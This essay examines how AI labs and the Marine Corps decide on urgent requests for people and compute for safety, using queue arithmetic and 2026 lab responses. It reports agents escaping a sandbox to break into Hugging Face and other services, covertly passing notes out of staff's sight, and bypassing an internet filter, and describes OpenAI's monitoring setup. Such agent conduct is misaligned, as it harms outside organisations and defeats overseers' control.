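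By 2012 the results looked better. Inside Defense reported GAO's finding that 26 of 30 projects had met, or expected to meet, the Pentagon's goal of delivering equipment within two years. But more than half had fallen behind schedule, and GAO listed several that spent at least nine months in the early stages even though the equipment was already on the market. GAO recommended shortening the time needed to choose a product and sign a contract. It records that the Pentagon responded by setting up a senior group to answer commanders faster.

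The Marine Corps made a simpler change in 2008. It began requiring the Combat Development Command to send every urgent request to the oversight council for a decision, and it introduced an online system that let commanders track their requests. Under those rules the working group couldn't have withheld Hejlik's request from the council, although the council could still have taken a long time to decide or said no.

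Another remedy is a US law that requires the heads of the armed services and the major commands to send Congress a list of priorities the Pentagon's budget left unfunded, shortly after the president proposes the budget. In 2023 the Marine Corps put a $1.7 billion ship at the top of its list, and Congress later provided part of the money. That year the Pentagon's chief financial official supported ending the requirement, arguing that each commander asks for more without weighing the request against everyone else's. Commanders may also leave a popular item out of the budget because they expect Congress to add it.

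An AI company could have its head of safety send the board a quarterly list of requests that executives had refused or put off, with the cost and consequences of each. This would help with long research projects, but the list would usually arrive too late for a launch six weeks away.

### How long a queue takes

Executives who intend to answer every request can still leave a team waiting too long. Under Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, the average wait in a steady queue is the backlog divided by the number of decisions per week. If an AI company has 40 chip requests waiting and its executives decide five a week, the average wait is eight weeks. The hospital-network team can therefore expect its answer two weeks after the model is released.

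The test takes three weeks, so the team needs an answer within that time. If the executives decide five requests a week, they can meet that deadline only if no more than 15 are waiting. With 40 waiting, they would have to decide more than 13 a week.

These are long-run averages, and they assume that new requests arrive about as fast as executives decide old ones. They are also accurate only if the company counts just the real decisions. If executives answer five requests a week but send two back for more analysis, and those two later return, the executives decide only three a week. The average wait is then more than 13 weeks, although the company could truthfully report that it answers five requests a week.

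If executives make five decisions a week, an urgent channel might reserve two of them for requests tied to a launch. Such a channel shortens the wait only if few requests use it.

| | Urgent requests waiting | Average urgent wait | Other requests waiting | Average wait for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few requests marked urgent | 4 | 2 weeks | 36 | 12 weeks |
| Half marked urgent | 20 | 10 weeks | 20 | Almost 7 weeks |

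When half the requests are labeled urgent, the urgent ones wait longer than the rest. The company therefore needs a strict test for urgency, such as whether the launch date and minimum running time leave less than a month for a decision. It could also treat an urgent request as refused if it is still open after a week, and name the executive responsible. The hospital-network team would still have no chips, but it could appeal with two weeks to spare.

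### Deferrals at AI developers

Very little public evidence shows that AI developers defer safety requests in these ways. Meta's case is the closest, but Nick Clegg's request concerned social media, and accounts differ on whether Mark Zuckerberg ignored or rejected it. Google's 2024 pause interrupted research already under way rather than leaving a request unanswered.

The people who described the Superalignment team's experience at OpenAI mostly spoke of refusals. A request could still be deferred by accident if a team just misses one of the research chiefs' scheduled reviews. When Mark Chen says OpenAI can't fund a project "right now", this could be a polite refusal or a real postponement, depending on whether anyone looks at the project again.

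Clear examples may be lacking because AI developers answer safety teams promptly, or because a researcher who never got an answer has little to show a reporter. The Marines' request became a public case partly because Hejlik had signed a dated document and sent it into a tracking system that auditors could later examine. If an AI safety team asks its manager for chips in conversation, there may be no record of the request.

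## What makes leaders release people and compute for safety

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed valuable training and put more compute or engineers into safety work. Neither company has said that a safety team's request led to the changes. Other possible triggers are an incident, pressure from staff, and a safety condition, which is a standard that a company says it must meet before it trains, uses or releases a model.

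### Conditions that block valuable work

In the earlier example with invented numbers, executives gave chips to a coding tool worth $5 million to the company and turned down hospital-network tests worth $2 million. Suppose the company has also said that it won't release its new model, which will earn $10 million a week, until those tests are finished. Making the team wait three weeks for chips would then cost the company $30 million, six times what the coding tool would bring in, so the executives approve the request even though their views about hospitals haven't changed.

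The $30 million also gives executives a reason to weaken the condition. They could accept a shorter test, decide that the condition doesn't cover this model, or rewrite the condition. If the company wrote the condition itself, any of these may cost less than a delay.

Conditions of this kind in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks helped a safety team get more time in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg article, reports that team members warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and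 Anthropic released it slightly late. A worse result would have required the company to add safeguards, weaken the model or delay it further.

Anthropic has also loosened its conditions. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections before it had fully defined the fourth level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, which were still missing.

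A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. To argue that training had to stop until a safeguard worked, a safety team now also had to show that the company was well ahead, which might be impossible in a close race. Anthropic's reasoning has some force, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the pledge became weakest when competition was close, which is also when executives would be most tempted to skip safety work.

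Nine months later Anthropic delayed training anyway. It evidently didn't need the old pledge to do so, but a safety team can't rely on a voluntary delay.

### The Hugging Face breach

Companies often look for a solution only after something has gone wrong. Richard Cyert and James March made this part of their theory of business decisions in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, managers set targets and mostly leave a procedure alone while results meet those targets. When results fall short, managers search for a fix close to the symptom and to what the firm already does, and stop once they find one that is good enough. They also adjust their targets in response to experience and the results of comparable firms.

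Applied to safety, the theory predicts that leaders will release resources quickly after an incident, mostly to prevent a repeat, and that the effort will fade once the problem seems solved. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge matches the first part of this prediction.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also attacked four other services. OpenAI staff later said that the agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without the company's knowledge.

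OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the company's account of its response to the breach. OpenAI immediately paused any work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

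The pauses ended, but OpenAI's expanded monitoring needs resources for as long as the models run. Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools.

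The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

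OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, and says this varies a good deal between workloads. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this doesn't mean a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers go to alignment. Monitoring's share of the company's total compute depends on how much of that total is monitored inference. If 30 percent were, monitoring would use 6 percent of the total (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06).

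| Monitored inference as a share of all compute | Cost of monitoring as a share of all compute | On a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | About 35,000 H100 equivalents |
| 30% | 6% | About 105,000 |
| 50% | 10% | About 174,000 |

OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest. If the company has no spare chips and keeps the monitored work at full size, the extra 6 percent has to come from the other 70 percent of its compute, shrinking that share by about 9 percent. A spokesperson said in August that the extra compute was for internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it. By November OpenAI was also monitoring most external uses of its frontier models, so the August estimate may no longer cover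 all the compute used for monitoring.

Even the figure in the lowest row is about 70 times what the hospital-network team wants, but it covers only monitoring. OpenAI says it is also investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no figure for that. It gives a number only for the part of its response closest to the failure, as Cyert and March would have predicted.

The new security rules also delayed some safety work. OpenAI required its strictest protections for everything involving Astra and for all other cyber work, and in mid-August many of these workloads had yet to resume. The hospital-network tests would probably have been among them. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads to the secure environments first, so the team would have waited less than others. But even a short wait matters with six weeks to launch. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic suspended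 certain cybersecurity tests after its own models got into outside systems.

The breach was expensive as well as embarrassing. Experts told Fortune in August that the compute OpenAI used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A set of hospital-network tests, which takes 500 chips for three weeks, would cost about $2.9 million at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, so the investigation used about as much compute as one to five sets of those tests.

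OpenAI's response continued after August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the same pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts the resources followed another failure, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without one.

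### Anthropic's delay and transfers

According to The Next Web, Anthropic at first argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. It made this argument in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, and cited a 186-page risk report.

The following month, Amodei (2026) took a different position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, though he considered such incidents less severe.

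On 30 November he announced the training delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 further employees to safety work. ABC News reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Mathur reports that the second group of transfers includes some of Anthropic's senior technical team leaders. They bring experience and influence, and losing them will affect their old teams more than losing recent recruits would. But the delay probably makes the transfers less disruptive, because some of the engineers who would run pre-training for Anthropic's next model have less to do in the meantime. If 100 people work on safety for six weeks, they provide 600 person-weeks of work, compared with 5,200 if they stay for a year.

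Much of the work protects Anthropic as well as the public. The company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and is replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic would bear a large share of the harm if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because they are some of its most valuable property. Protecting them is therefore safety work that a profit-minded executive would fund without much persuasion. The split of transferred employees between this work and alignment research isn't public.

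Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research that makes later models more capable, but safety and security staff may use it once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Safety teams therefore get the newest model before capability researchers do, which rarely happens. The wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, though he says Anthropic could lengthen it.

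### Staff who speak up and staff who leave

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how people can respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more willing to try voice first, and the possibility of exit makes managers more likely to listen.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though their customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. If the most worried members of a safety team resign, the team could likewise lose the people most likely to speak up.

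The warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still the best example of voice at an AI developer, because the staff spoke to the chief executive before the launch and he gave them time. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be another. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers. The staff obtained a delay in both cases, but neither account mentions extra people or chips.

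Public letters are harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach in July, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" urged coordination to slow AI development. Forlini describes the signatories as top safety experts and says they wanted countries to coordinate their pace, while The Next Web describes a joint letter from the labs asking governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) names Jakub Pachocki, who allocates OpenAI's research chips with Mark Chen, as a signatory, so employees who signed were partly agreeing with a boss. The letter may have made it easier for leaders to slow down without looking weak, but on these descriptions it was aimed at governments and didn't ask any company for chips or staff.

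Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, resigned in September. The State of AI reports that he told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings* mentions a resignation, probably his, with a warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his September essay within days, but he gave other reasons for it and had probably been working on an essay of that length for some time.

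Robinson's resignation is even harder to connect with any decision about resources. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and, had he stayed, could have argued for strict conditions in the next version. The Next Web cites an Axios report that OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment staff had also left by August. Departures like these may embarrass a company into committing more resources to safety, but they also leave fewer people to use those resources.

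Sam Altman has sometimes sounded unmoved when employees leave or complain. Explaining why OpenAI had lost safety researchers, he told The New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. When employees raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, he told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." An employee who heard that might reasonably expect little from complaining about chips for safety research, though the contracts are a different subject.

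The pressure that Amodei sees in recruitment is similar to the pressure from resignations, but it comes from candidates who decline to join. It should work best for practices that candidates can see from outside, such as a published policy or an announced delay, and less well for decisions they can't see, such as refusing a request for 500 chips.

### Which trigger caused which change

The order of events makes all three triggers look plausible, because so much happened within five months.

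| Change | What had happened before it | Reason the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI stops some tool use in research clusters (July) | The Hugging Face breach | The breach |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks (by August) | The breach, the July letter, perhaps early Astra results | Time to meet its own standards |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Researchers' concerns, further incidents | Time to meet its own standards |
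| Anthropic delays pre-training and moves more than 100 staff (November) | Breaches at several companies, Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's share sale | A higher standard of safety |

The July decision is the easiest to explain. It came immediately after the breach and applied to the kind of work that had gone wrong, and OpenAI describes it as a response to the breach.

The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had added urgency. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had also committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, but the dates make it doubtful that this commitment caused the pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the two weeks had ended by then, the pause began no later than 4 August,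 three days before OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level. Early test results could still have worried people before that decision, and the decision may explain why the largest run stayed on hold.

OpenAI also took a smaller step that seems unrelated to Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it had failed in ways that existing tests missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests, so an incident can lead a company to release some resources for safety even if it doesn't reach the news.

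An incident doesn't always lead to a public pause. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. Google doesn't appear to have announced anything comparable to OpenAI's pause. It may have moved people or chips quietly, or the breaches may have been less serious. But if an incident were enough by itself to prompt a response, there would probably have been some sign of one at Google before September.

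Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern prompted Anthropic's delay. This is compatible with his September essay if he meant that nothing new had gone wrong at Anthropic. By his account, the delay followed from the company's decision to raise the safety standards it must meet before training. The Hugging Face breach is the best candidate for what persuaded Amodei and his colleagues to raise them, because he had named it in September. Minutes of the meeting where they chose the new standards, or a draft from before the breach, would be much better evidence than the order of events.

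### Publicity, disclosure and the freedom to reverse

Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the companies that made them. Nobody independent has confirmed how many people Anthropic moved or how much compute OpenAI's monitoring uses.

Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement carries more legal risk than in a blog post, supports part of the company's account. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in the October filing that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Anthropic also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

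It isn't clear whether this was the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. If it was, investors already knew about it, and the November announcement added only the January date, the transfers and the greater emphasis on alignment. If it wasn't, Anthropic has postponed pre-training twice. The prospectus came out before the November transfers, so it can't confirm them.

thezvi reads the same prospectus less favourably. In his view it plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and implies that the company won't pace itself alone. Anthropic then announced a delay without waiting for its rivals, so he may have underestimated it, or the company may have described itself cautiously to investors. A six-week delay is also small enough to fit his reading.

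Anthropic responds to doubts about self-reporting mainly by letting outsiders in. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that was promising to slow down and worried only about its image might have preferred not to publish that. But METR's reported findings don't cover how many engineers had moved to safety. thezvi adds that evaluators at the AI companies haven't received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, which he attributes partly to the companies' wish to protect their secrets. OpenAI has also brought in METR, along with the research group Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike, to examine the Hugging Face breach.

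Both companies can reverse what they have done. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than delay for a fixed period. Anthropic's delay is closer to her idea than a fixed delay would be, because Amodei can extend it. He also decides when the standard has been met.

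The announcements also brought benefits. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's movement in a new, volatile share proves little about the cause, but investors plainly didn't punish the company. Some coverage made the sacrifice sound larger than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but also notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months. The Associated Press mentions only the delay in training.

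The companies reply that the costs are real. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and OpenAI says its new security standards were very costly and held up frontier research. According to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026), Altman has said OpenAI won't sell shares to the public until it can make confident safety claims, because investors might push it to put their expectations first. If he keeps to this, OpenAI is giving up something valuable, though it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that slower releases wouldn't hurt the company's revenue growth. If she is right, the pauses cost less than they seem to and are weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a lot for safety.

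### Signs that the resources lasted

Anthropic's transfers may not last once pre-training begins, because the engineers' old teams will want them back. A headcount taken in December would therefore be little evidence of a lasting change. Figures from six and twelve months later would be more useful, especially if Anthropic counted full-time equivalents and separated security from alignment.

| Change reported in 2026 | What would show that it lasted |
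| --- | --- |
| More than 100 staff moved at Anthropic | Staff still on each kind of safety work after 6 and 12 months, and whether Anthropic replaced those who left |
| Monitoring overhead of about 20% at OpenAI | The share of all inference monitored each quarter, and how many planted problems the monitors catch |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | The written standard, the date Anthropic met it, and who checked |
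| Anthropic's 14-day wait | For each new model, the date training ended and the date capability research with it began |

A fall in the monitoring overhead wouldn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had lost interest. Better detectors could cut it from 20 percent to 10 while watching the same work and catching as many problems, which would leave safety no worse and free compute for other uses. But the overhead would also halve if OpenAI stopped watching half the work. The table therefore pairs coverage with planted problems, in which testers make a model misbehave on purpose to see whether the monitors detect it.

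The figures should also cover a busy period with no recent incident. Cyert and March's theory implies that managers will then feel the least need to look for problems, and a launch gives other teams their best arguments for taking back people and chips. Suppose the hospital-network team asks for 500 chips in late 2027, six weeks before a launch and after a year without a public breach. If it gets them within a week, and before July 2026 similar teams were waiting a month, the company has changed how it treats ordinary requests.
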